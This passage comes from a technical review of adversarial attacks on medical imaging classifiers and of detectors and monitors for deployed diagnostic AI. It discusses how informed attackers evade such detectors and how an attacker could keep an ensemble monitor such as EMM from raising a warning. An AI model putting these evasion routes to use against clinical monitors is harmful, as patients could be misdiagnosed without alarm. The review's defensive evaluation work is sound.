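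$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{d(x_i,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i)=y_i \;\text{ and }\; g(\hat{x})\in\{y_i,\bot\}\right]$$

Here g is the model together with its detector, x̂ is any altered version at a distance d of at most ε from the original, and ⊥ stands for a refusal. An image counts only if the system labels the original correctly and, for each altered version, either refuses it or labels it correctly.

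Tramèr proves that refusing an attacked scan is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though the detector does not have to work out what the scan showed before the attack. A detector that works for all changes up to ε can be turned into a classifier that answers correctly for changes up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has changed a scan by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered scan, the label is correct. If it refuses, the software can search all images within ε/2 of the altered scan for one that the detector accepts. The search succeeds because the original is among them. The image it finds is at most ε from the original, so its label is also correct.

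The search would take far too long on a real network, so this classifier is impractical. The proof is still a good check on published claims, because researchers know of no way to make a model more robust just by allowing it unlimited computing time. One detector for small everyday photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that were true, the slow classifier would reach 75% at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr found implausible claims of this kind for 12 of 14 published detectors, most of which their developers had tested only against fixed attacks. Stronger attacks later broke some of the 14.

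### Detectors that examine the network's features

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Several detectors check whether the features of a new image resemble those of training images with the same label. One of them uses the *kernel density*, which is high when many training images lie close by:

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k}\exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

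X_k is the set of training images from class k, the class the model assigned to the new image x. The function z gives an image's features, and σ determines how quickly a training image's contribution to the density falls with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and the class has three training images. If they are at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from a genuine scan, the scan's density is 0.50. If they are at distances of 2, 2 and 3 from an altered scan, that scan's density is 0.01, and the detector rejects it.

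*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If points are spread evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the distance includes four times as many neighbours, which gives a dimension of 2. In a solid block, it includes eight times as many, which gives a dimension of 3. The detector relies on LID being different around altered images.

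The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features lie from the average of their class, relative to how much the class normally varies in that direction. A deviation of 5 is unremarkable for a feature that normally varies by 10, but extreme for one that normally varies by 1.

Ma and colleagues tested kernel density and LID on the retinal, chest and skin models they had attacked. They also tested a detector that used the features of the second-to-last layer directly. They trained each detector on genuine images and their altered versions. The table shows each detector's AUC for separating the two.

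| | Retina, FGSM | Retina, PGD | Chest, FGSM | Chest, PGD | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LID | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Features alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Detectors using kernel density or the features alone had AUCs above 0.98 in every test, including those with two further attacks. Ma and colleagues say that such detectors often have AUCs below 0.80 against some of the same attacks on everyday photographs. Medical images may therefore be easier to protect than everyday photographs, as well as easier to attack.

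One explanation for why attacks on medical images can be detected is that they disturb features far from the lesion. Heat maps of the areas that influenced the network's answer showed that an attack on an everyday photograph moved the network's focus to another part of the same object, such as from a cat's ear to its face, while an attack on a medical image moved it from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The features of a genuine medical image are also simple and often occupy only a small part of the network's internal map, so activity elsewhere is easier to detect.

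This explanation also points to a limit of the result, because the attacks came from research on everyday photographs and were not designed to look medically plausible. Ma and colleagues warn that attacks concentrated on the lesion itself might produce features that no detector can distinguish from normal ones.

They also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the others, and report an AUC of 1.00 in every case. However, they used the same underlying images for training and testing, so the detectors may have partly memorised the genuine ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognise a new attack on a new patient's image.

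### Detection and the size of the change

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023), Joel, Avesta and colleagues varied the size of the adversarial change to the image, which most earlier medical studies had kept fixed. They trained networks to recognise cancer on chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. A PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.004, about one grey level, reduced the networks' accuracy from 75% to 26% on CT, from 76% to 24% on mammograms and from 92% to 8% on MRI.

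They then trained five detectors on genuine images and images altered with a method similar to PGD. The table shows the accuracy of three of these detectors against PGD. Half of the test images were genuine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | CT, 0.004 | CT, 0.008 | Mammogram, 0.004 | Mammogram, 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 | MRI, 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
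| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 80.5% | 93.5% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 95.8% | 67.1% | 78.9% | 86.9% | 97.9% |

Larger changes were easier to detect. The detectors often missed the smallest ones, but these also did less damage to the diagnosis. Joel and colleagues conclude that detection works best against the most harmful attacks. This is only partly true for MRI, where a perturbation budget of 0.004 was enough to ruin the diagnosis, but the DenseNet detector still misclassified one image in five.

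Detectors trained on smaller changes to the input were better at finding small changes, but when the training changes were too slight, the detectors could not learn to tell attacked inputs from clean ones. A maker who trains a detector on changes of one maximum size should therefore test it at several smaller sizes.

Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training, on test sets in which half of the images were altered. Both methods reached 76% accuracy on CT. Detection was more accurate on mammograms (76% against 67% for adversarial training) and less accurate on MRI (74% against 88%). The comparison favours detection, because its accuracy excludes the altered images that the detector rejected, whereas the adversarially trained model had to classify those images correctly.

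### Medical Aegis

The attackers in these two studies did not try to deceive the detector. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) reports that attackers who knew how such detectors worked have since evaded them, and proposes a defence intended to withstand informed attackers as well.

Yao and colleagues measured how far an attacker can push the features in different layers of a network that analyzes retinal photographs. By changing each pixel by up to 4/256, an attack could raise the average feature value by 7% in the first layer they measured and by 481% in the second-last. An attacker therefore has much less control over the early layers, and traces of the attack may remain there. Compressing the image as a JPEG before analysis reduced the attacker's control in every layer they measured. At a JPEG quality of 70, the increase in the second-last layer was 54%.

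The defence uses both findings. The software compresses every image at a quality of 80, then passes it to the diagnostic network. A separate detector for each diagnosis examines features from four depths of that network. During training, an attack repeatedly generates altered images designed to get past the detector, and the detector learns to reject them. This is adversarial training applied to the detector instead of the diagnostic model.

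The researchers tested the defence on retinal photographs and children's chest X-rays, with two network architectures and changes of up to 16/256. Against attacks that used full knowledge of the detector, its AUC was 0.90 to 0.93 without compression and 0.99 to 1.00 with it.

These results are better than the older detectors' results, but the attacks tested may not have been the strongest possible. The complete defence had its lowest AUCs, 0.92 and 0.94 on retinal photographs, against a standard attack that took no account of the detector. Informed attacks should do at least as much damage. The comparison is inexact because the standard attack limited the overall size of the change rather than the largest change to any pixel. Yao and colleagues suspect that their detector may be overfitted to informed attacks.

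Tramèr's proof gives another reason for doubt. On retinal photographs, the complete Medical Aegis defence caught 100% of one group of informed attacks while refusing 10% of genuine images. Suppose the diagnostic model also misreads 10% of genuine images. If those attacks were the worst possible, the system's robust accuracy would be at least 80% at a budget of 16/256. By Tramèr's proof, a slow classifier with at least 80% robust accuracy at 8/256 would then exist. The best adversarially trained model in the tests by Dong and colleagues reached only 49% at nearly the same budget. Their retinal photographs were different and probably harder to classify, since even ordinary training gave only 71% accuracy without an attack. Still, the gap is large enough that other researchers should attack Medical Aegis before a manufacturer relies on it.

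A false alarm rate of 10% would also be too high for most hospitals. A department with 1,000 genuine scans a day would have to deal with 100 refusals.

### The noise test of October 2026

A newer method needs no additional network and no training. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, posted in October, add random noise to the image and check how far the model's prediction moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, or nearly eight grey levels. The software repeats this eight times and takes the median change. It flags the image if the change exceeds

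$$\theta = 2 \cdot \text{std}(t)$$

where t is the list of changes that the same noise causes on genuine images. If those changes follow a normal distribution, about 5% of genuine images exceed this threshold.

The test works only if the network's output is less stable around altered images than around genuine ones. The linear model from the discussion of pixel changes does not meet this condition. Noise of this strength typically moves its logit by 224 × 0.02 × 0.03, or about 0.13, for both the genuine scan (logit 2) and the altered one (logit −1.9). The probability changes by about 0.01 in both cases, so the test would not tell the two scans apart.

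Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, had found this instability in deep networks for everyday photographs. Adding noise partly undid the attack and moved the scores back towards the correct class. Their own noise test detected 99% of altered images, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. They attribute the instability to the way common attacks work, so a different attack might avoid it.

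Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska tested their version on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks. On average across all combinations, it detected 94.8% of altered images and flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. The detection rate, averaged over the four attacks, ranged from 89.0% for a vision transformer on retinal photographs to 99.1% for a ResNet on chest X-rays.

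These averages leave out images that the model had misread before the attack and attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. Another table in the paper gives the ResNet's results on all 624 chest X-rays, with a threshold the researchers set by hand. The detection rate there was 86.1%, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. In the main results, the detection rate for the same model and X-rays was 99.1%.

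Part of that difference matters little to patients. When an attack fails and the detector misses it, the diagnosis is still correct, although the hospital has failed to notice an intruder. An attacker also has little reason to alter an image that the model already misreads, and without the 67 X-rays of this kind, the detection rate was 93.8%. A more useful figure would be the share of all attempts that end in a wrong diagnosis without an alarm. PGD changed the diagnosis in 93% to 100% of images, and the test missed 4.4% of the successful attacks, so this share was about 4%.

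Two features of the experiment probably made detection easier. The researchers tried five noise strengths and chose the one that worked best, apparently on the same images they used to report the results. The multi-step attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which left their altered images just past the border between the two diagnoses, where a little noise can push them back.

The larger problem is that the researchers ran no adaptive attack, yet their conclusion lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. They write that noise destroys the attacker's changes, but most of the altered ECGs of Han and colleagues still misled the network after added noise and further smoothing. Some changes can therefore survive noise, at least for ECGs.

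Roth and colleagues also claimed that an attacker who knew of their test could not evade it, and they tried counter-attacks designed to do so. *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection* describes informed attacks on a detector that also measures how an image responds to added disturbances. In one experiment, the attacker knew every detail of the detector. In another, the attacker trained a separate copy of it on limited data and used that copy to prepare the altered images.

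To support the claim, a new evaluation would need to attack the whole system, including the noise and the threshold. The attack would have to seek a wrong diagnosis and a stable prediction at the same time, and continue after the diagnosis changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lets researchers assume that the attacker doesn't know the fresh random noise, but not that the method is secret. It recommends that attacks on randomised defences account for many draws of the noise, and that researchers check whether the attack succeeds when the noise is fixed. If the attack fails even then, it may be faulty.

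The guide also recommends reporting a full curve of detection rates against false alarm rates, since a single threshold can hide a poor trade-off. Researchers should increase the attack budget until the attack always succeeds, to show where the protection ends. For a medical detector, they should choose the noise strength and threshold on one group of patients and report results on another. The claim would be credible if few attempts in these tests produced a wrong diagnosis without an alarm.

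### One attacked scan in 10,000

Suppose the reported figures are correct and no attacker adapts to the test. Whether a hospital can act on an alarm then depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of all scans is altered, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false alarm rate}}$$

With one altered scan in 10,000, a detection rate of 94.8% and a false alarm rate of 3%, this is

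$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.948}{0.0001 \times 0.948 + 0.9999 \times 0.03} \approx 0.003$$

A hospital with 1,000 scans a day would get about 30 false alarms daily and one altered scan every ten days, so only about 0.3% of alarms would be real. Staff would have to investigate more than 300 genuine scans for each altered one, and after a few weeks they would probably stop looking carefully.

Even a detector that caught every attack would not noticeably raise the share of real alarms, which is still about 0.3% at the lower detection rate of 86.1%. For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.01%, or one false alarm every ten days.

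Showing that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.01% takes far more images than these studies used. If a detector raises no false alarms on n genuine scans, its false alarm rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The test would therefore need about 30,000 genuine scans with no false alarms, but the noise test's chest X-ray set had 624.

One attack per 10,000 scans is also a high estimate, since nobody has confirmed an attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use. If one scan in a million were attacked, a hospital would see about 32,000 false alarms for every true one.

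### Where a detector still helps

An alarm is more likely to be real when there is already reason to suspect an attack. Suppose the hospital has found an intruder in its archive and believes the intruder altered about one in 20 scans from a certain night. The share of alarms that are real then rises to 62%. But if the hospital also has trustworthy hashes, it can check every scan against them and find which files have changed. The detector is therefore useful mainly for scans without a trusted original, such as those that arrive on a CD from an outside practice.

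An insurer that decides payments from submitted photographs is in a similar position. The sender has a motive to alter the image, and the insurer has no original to compare it with. If one photograph in 100 were altered, about 24% of alarms would be correct, which could justify asking for a new photograph. But a sender who cheats repeatedly can see which images the insurer rejects and adjust later ones. A feature-based or noise-based detector would accept a genuine photograph taken from a favourable angle.

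*A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* argues that a detector which fails against a fully informed attacker can still have practical value, but that the failure limits the security that can be claimed for it. In a hospital, a noise test might stop someone who uses a standard attack without knowing that the test exists. The test needs only eight additional passes through the network and no retraining. But a maker should not present it as protection against a determined attacker, or use it in place of signatures and access controls.

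If the software responds to an alarm by withholding the flag and leaving the scan in its usual place in the queue, an attacker can delay the reading of a bleed by triggering the detector. It is safer to tell the radiologist that the model has given no reliable answer and to move the scan forward. With 30 alarms among 1,000 scans, this would not disrupt the worklist much.

Some false alarms are useful. In the test on 624 chest X-rays, the detector flagged 1.8% of the genuine images on which the model's prediction was clearly correct, and 5.4% of those on which it was less certain or wrong. Noise shifts a prediction more easily when the model is uncertain, so a flagged scan may deserve a second look even if nobody has tampered with it.

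## Judging a single output when the right answer is unknown

Most of a diagnostic model's wrong answers are not caused by an attacker, so a detector of altered scans will not catch them. When the model flags a possible bleed in the worklist, nobody yet knows whether the patient has one. Staff can only judge how far to trust that answer from the evidence they have.

An *anomalous output* is one that this evidence makes clearly less likely to be correct than the model's outputs usually are. A check for anomalous outputs can therefore flag correct outputs and miss wrong ones.

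### Four results that are easy to confuse

Suppose a maker developed a head-CT model on scans taken without contrast agent (a dye that brightens blood vessels) and set its operating threshold at 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| Scan | Score | Similar to the development data? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed in a rare location | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Faint bright spot, in fact calcium | 0.52 | Yes | No |
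| Large bleed on a scan with contrast agent | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| Thin bleed along the skull | 0.03 | Yes | No |

The bleed in a rare location is an unusual but correct result. A monitor that raised an alarm at every unusual diagnosis would also flag correct ones like this, where the software had helped.

The bright spot gives a low-confidence result because its score is close to the threshold. This result is wrong, but a tiny real bleed could have the same score.

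The scan with contrast agent is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data used to develop the model. The model's past accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether this output is correct, though a large bleed may still be obvious.

The model is confidently wrong about the thin bleed. The scan looks ordinary and the score is far from the threshold, so neither gives the radiologist a reason to doubt the answer. Such misses are typical. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) reports that a detector run on the scans of 2,167 emergency patients often missed small or subtle bleeds.

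### The score and its calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the disease is present:

$$P(Y=1 \mid s(X)=p) = p$$

Here s(X) is the score for scan X, and Y is 1 if the scan shows a bleed. Of 100 scans with a score of 0.03, three should show a bleed. The thin bleed in the table may be one of those three. So even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, and we cannot tell from the score which of the 100 scans they are.

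Calibration also depends on how common the disease is. If the share of patients with a bleed changes from π to π′ and the scans otherwise look the same, the correct odds become

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.67 that was accurate where 10% of patients had a bleed should fall to 0.27 where 2% do. A hospital can correct the scores this way, but this does not change their order, so it does not make them better at picking out errors.

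In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how well a classifier's score identifies its false flags. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one US hospital, then tested both models at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false. The distance between score and threshold separated correct flags from false ones with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the convolutional network's flags farthest from the threshold reduced the share of false flags from 57% to 42%.

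The threshold did not work when the network was used at a different hospital. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, although the network still ranked these X-rays well (an AUC above 0.82). Almost every missed case would have looked like an ordinary negative result.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the model's answer. Manufacturers often provide these so that radiologists can spot answers based on irrelevant parts of the image. Adding a measure of how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest never raised the AUC for error detection by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, plausible heat maps were associated with correct answers at one hospital and with incorrect answers at another.

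### Distance from the development data

A monitor can also measure how far a scan lies from the cases on which the model worked well, using the Mahalanobis distance or a similar measure. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) does this for software that outlines organs or lesions. The method draws the software's outline on the image, converts the result into numbers with a general image model, and measures how far those numbers are from those of reference cases. It requires no access to the monitored software, and the hospital needs only summary statistics of the reference cases, not the cases themselves.

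A distance on its own means little to a clinician, so *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* proposes showing it next to the smallest, largest and middle range of distances in the training data.

Unusual inputs produce more errors. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025), artefacts multiplied the odds of a false positive from a deployed haemorrhage detector by 3.8, and one brand of scanner multiplied them by 7. If that brand was rare in the development data, a distance score could have flagged its scans. But the score measures only how unfamiliar an input is, so it would flag the large bleed on the contrast scan, where the model was right, but not the thin bleed along the skull.

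### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single answer and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024) applies it to haemorrhage detection.

In the version that treats each label separately, the maker collects n scans with confirmed bleeds that the model did not train on. For each it computes how badly "bleed" fits, for example as 1 minus the score. With an allowed error rate α, the cut-off q is the k-th smallest of these values, where

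$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scans and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest value is 0.80, the software includes "bleed" in the set for every new scan that scores at least 0.20. The maker does the same for "no bleed" with bleed-free scans, and may find that the set should include this label for scores up to 0.55. The faint spot at 0.52 then gets both labels, which means "undecided". The thin bleed at 0.03 gets only "no bleed".

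The guarantee for a new patient who has a bleed is

$$P(\text{"bleed"} \in C(X_{n+1})) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where C is the set of labels. It rests on one assumption, called exchangeability: the new scan and the n earlier ones could have come in any order with equal probability. The new scan is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all 100 values. It stays within the cut-off if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of at least 95%. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be good. A poor model simply produces many undecided sets.

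Treating the labels separately matters because a pooled guarantee of 90% could be met even if the software left "bleed" out of every set in a hospital where one patient in ten has a bleed.

The probability that a particular set is right can also differ from 95%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed. The guarantee allows 45 of the 900 healthy patients to get a set containing only "bleed". If 88 of the patients with a bleed get the same set, 45 of these 133 sets are wrong, or about a third. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration scans that could have been drawn. With 99 calibration scans, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

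A new scanner or a change in the kinds of bleed that patients have can break the assumption of exchangeability. An attacker who alters a scan breaks that assumption deliberately. The method also needs the model's score, which many hospitals never see.

### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

Other models can judge an output without access to the score. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), built at Stanford for commercial products that report only "bleed" or "no bleed". The results below come from the May 2025 preprint; *npj Digital Medicine* published the final article in October.

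EMM consists of five convolutional networks of different designs. Fang and colleagues trained each one on 18,370 head CTs from a public competition held in 2019 by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Each network reads the same scan as the commercial tool and gives its own yes or no. The number that agree with the tool determines the level of confidence:

| Networks that agree | Tool reports a bleed | Tool reports no bleed |
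|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

The thresholds are lopsided. If the tool reports no bleed but four of the five networks detect one, the radiologist still gets no warning. Fang and colleagues chose the thresholds based on radiologists' advice and the tool's accuracy at each level of agreement.

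They tested EMM on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The results for a tool with FDA clearance were:

| | Tool correct | Tool wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed reported, all five agree | 632 | 21 | 97% |
| Bleed reported, fewer agree | 151 | 39 | 79% |
| No bleed reported, all five agree | 847 | 117 | 88% |
| No bleed reported, fewer agree | 697 | 415 | 63% |

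Agreement is clearly informative, but the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and all five networks also missed 117 of those.

Full agreement occurred on 55% of the scans, which were marked "increased confidence". The reported accuracy gains and false alarms imply that about 38% were marked "similar" and about 6% "decreased". By the same estimate, EMM warned of roughly 120 of the tool's 592 errors, or one in five. Another 138 errors (23%) were marked "increased confidence", and the rest "similar". Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports these 138 failures as 4% of cases, which is their share of all scans. A radiologist who wants to know whether EMM will catch an error needs the share of errors instead.

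Fang and colleagues then resampled the scans to imitate hospitals where bleeds are rarer. For flags, they report relative accuracy gains of 4.7%, 11% and 38% when 30%, 15% and 5% of patients have a bleed, against false-alarm rates of 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. These figures are hard to compare, because the gain is relative to the accuracy of the flags alone, while the false alarms appear to be a share of all scans. Converted to approximate numbers per 1,000 scans, they look like this:

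| Patients with a bleed | False flags EMM warned about | Correct flags it warned about | Missed bleeds it warned about | Correct "no bleed" answers it warned about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 of 36 | 1 | 4 of 20 | 14 |
| 150 | 10 of 32 | 5 | 11 of 61 | 13 |
| 300 | 8 of 26 | 9 | 23 of 121 | 11 |

Warnings that a flagged bleed may be false are most reliable where bleeds are rare, and warnings that a "no bleed" answer may be wrong are most reliable where bleeds are common. Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about "no bleed" answers are worthwhile only at the highest prevalence, but that depends on how much work a second reading takes. At the lowest prevalence, 18 extra careful readings per 1,000 scans would point to four missed bleeds, which some departments might accept.

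Stanford Medicine says the favourable prevalence is found in emergency departments. The preprint reports the opposite for Stanford itself, where 6.5% of emergency scans showed a bleed, compared with 9.1% for outpatients and 34.8% for inpatients. A hospital should therefore set the thresholds for each department from that department's own counts.

The accuracy gains assume that radiologists correct every error EMM warns them about, but no radiologist used the monitor while reading. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, add that performance differed between sexes, age groups and racial groups.

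### A monitor trained on reports, and monitoring in live use

EMM needs thousands of labelled scans for each disease. The benefit of more data levelled off at about 10,000 scans, and an ensemble of four or five networks was enough. A hospital with 20 AI products would still need a separate ensemble for each one.

In December 2025, Camila Gonzalez, who also worked on EMM, presented a less resource-intensive alternative at the RSNA's annual meeting. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes how Gonzalez's team trained one foundation model on 4,648 head CTs and their radiology reports. The model turns each scan into a list of numbers, which the monitor uses to measure the scan's average distance from scans on which the commercial tool had correctly reported no bleed. If the tool reports no bleed on a scan that is far from these, it may have missed one.

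The tool had missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%. The monitor raised this to 75% with one distance threshold and 81% with another, recovering about 64 and 98 of the missed bleeds respectively. The rise in false positives was described as "moderate", without a figure, so it is unclear from these results whether the monitor is better than EMM. According to the abstract in *Research Presentation Session*, from a European Society of Radiology (ESR) meeting, the same model also made predictions for stroke, mass effect and midline shift. All results come from one hospital.

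Both teams worked with stored scans. Published accounts of live use from 2026 describe simpler methods. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic that together run more than 10,000 times a week. An automatic alert goes out when an algorithm fails to produce a result, but a person has to spot and report a useless result, such as an outline in the wrong place.

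*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform on which readers can rate every output. Of 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a clinically important missed finding, and 19 were for the wrong image series or the wrong side of the body. These ratings help improve the product, but they arrive only after the reader has noticed the problem. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* proposes a monitoring service for several hospitals, which has so far been tested only in simulation.

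### When all the models make the same mistake

Disagreement reveals an error only if the models fail on different scans. If each of five networks missed 20% of bleeds independently of the others, all five would miss about three bleeds in 10,000. The networks' errors in the EMM test were far from independent, since all five missed the same 22% of the bleeds that the commercial tool had missed.

The errors were shared partly because the scans are hard for any reader. Most showed extremely faint bleeds, or calcium or tumours that closely resemble blood. Bleed size was the strongest predictor of agreement. The monitor therefore tends not to flag the cases where a radiologist most needs help.

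Shared training data may be another reason. *A Real-World Demonstration of Machine Learning Generalizability* (2021) tested a separate model trained on the same RSNA scans. Like EMM, the model often missed thin bleeds under the skull and flagged tumours. The researchers attributed some of these errors to having few training examples of certain bleeds, and five designs trained on one collection share its gaps. Fang and colleagues do not know whether the commercial tool's maker also used the collection, but the collection's licence forbids commercial use, which makes this less likely.

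Models can also share an error because they received the same instructions, and a majority vote does not correct an error that most of them make. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used several language models to check a haemorrhage detector against radiologists' written reports. The prompt asked about "intracranial" bleeding without further detail, and the models often counted scalp bruises as such bleeding.

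Before relying on a monitor, a hospital can run it on scans that the tool is known to have misread and count how often the monitor agrees with the error. If the count is high, the monitor needs models trained on other data, or a different kind of signal.

### Would the monitor notice an adversarial example?

EMM could detect an attack that misleads the commercial tool but none of the five networks. If the attack hides a bleed, the warning appears only when all five networks disagree with the tool's "no bleed" result. An attacker who also misleads one network prevents the warning, and one who misleads all five gets the result marked as increased confidence. For an invented bleed, the attacker would have to mislead three networks.

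Images altered to fool one model often fool others, and two features of EMM could make this easier. All five of its networks started from ImageNet weights, and shared pretraining strengthened this transfer in most of the tests by Bortsova and colleagues. Fang and colleagues also planned to publish the code and weights, which would let an attacker compute changes against the whole ensemble at once.

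The EMM study reports no test with adversarial examples, so its detection figures do not apply to an attack. The closest measurement comes from the ECG study discussed earlier, in which an ordinary ensemble under attack marked only 16% of its wrong answers as uncertain. That ensemble was assessing its own answers, and the attacker had full access to it, so the 16% figure is a reason for caution about EMM more than an estimate of how EMM would perform under attack.

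The monitor is more useful against an attacker who alters only the copy of the scan in transit to the tool. If EMM fetches its own copy from the archive, its networks process the original scan, and their outputs will probably differ from the tool's. But if the attacker forges a bleed in the archive, every network receives the forged scan, and their agreement makes the forgery more convincing.

### How clinicians respond

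A warning helps only if it improves the clinician's reading. The EMM team's 2026 brief states that clinicians are more likely to use an AI result when it comes with clear information about its certainty. If so, wrongly reporting "increased confidence" could do harm, a risk the team also names.

Radiologists' trust in a tool can also change with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The falling rate alone doesn't show whether they learned when the software was right or stopped checking as carefully.

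AI advice limited to difficult cases had a small effect in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*. Radiologists' AUC was 0.830 without AI, 0.840 with it, and 0.843 in a scenario that brought in the AI's opinion for uncertain cases. Explanations may not protect clinicians from a faulty model. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

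None of these studies tests a reliability warning directly. A suitable trial would randomly assign scans to be read with or without the warning, and measure missed bleeds, unnecessary second looks and reading time. Until such results exist, a cautious hospital could show only the warnings and hide the mark of increased confidence. The mark would then not appear on errors that all the models share, although some radiologists may come to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance.

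## Detecting change across many outputs

If a head-CT tool starts to miss four bleeds in ten instead of one in ten, no single output shows the decline. The hospital can detect it only by counting results over many patients, and has to do so before it knows which results were right.

### Three kinds of change

A monitor compares recent scans with those from a reference period when the model worked well. In the table, X is the scan and Y is the correct answer.

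| Change in | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which scans arrive, P(X) | What a given scan means, P(Y given X) | A new CT scanner produces sharper images |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(Y) | What diseased and healthy patients' scans look like, P(X given Y) | The hospital becomes the regional trauma centre and sees more bleeds |
| Relation between input and disease | What a given scan means, P(Y given X) | Possibly everything visible in the scans | Better treatment means that fewer patients with a given chest X-ray die |

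*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from a chest X-ray whether a COVID-19 patient will die. As treatment improves, a patient with the same X-ray becomes less likely to die. The X-rays and the model's scores may look the same as before, so the only way to detect that the predictions have become too pessimistic is to compare them with patients' outcomes.

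A change in the inputs can be obvious but harmless. In many networks, the last step is a weighted sum of the features, such as 2a − b. If a new scanner raises a by 1 and b by 2 on every scan, both features shift but every score stays the same.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (October 2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues tested monitors on two chest X-ray networks with 1,024 features each. They shifted the features only in directions that the network's last step cancels out, so no output changed. A monitor that compared features still raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared outputs raised none. In a second experiment, they directly shifted the outputs of two other networks. The output monitor caught the four larger shifts and missed the two smallest, while the feature monitor missed all six.

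A hospital that tracks only features would investigate many harmless changes and could miss a harmful one. Across 30 simulated changes to the images, such as blur, noise and lower contrast, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The first two networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. The other two had AUCs above 0.76 and gave similar results.

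Outputs can also look stable while accuracy falls. The share of scans that a tool flags depends on the prevalence π:

$$\text{flagged share} = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false alarm rate}$$

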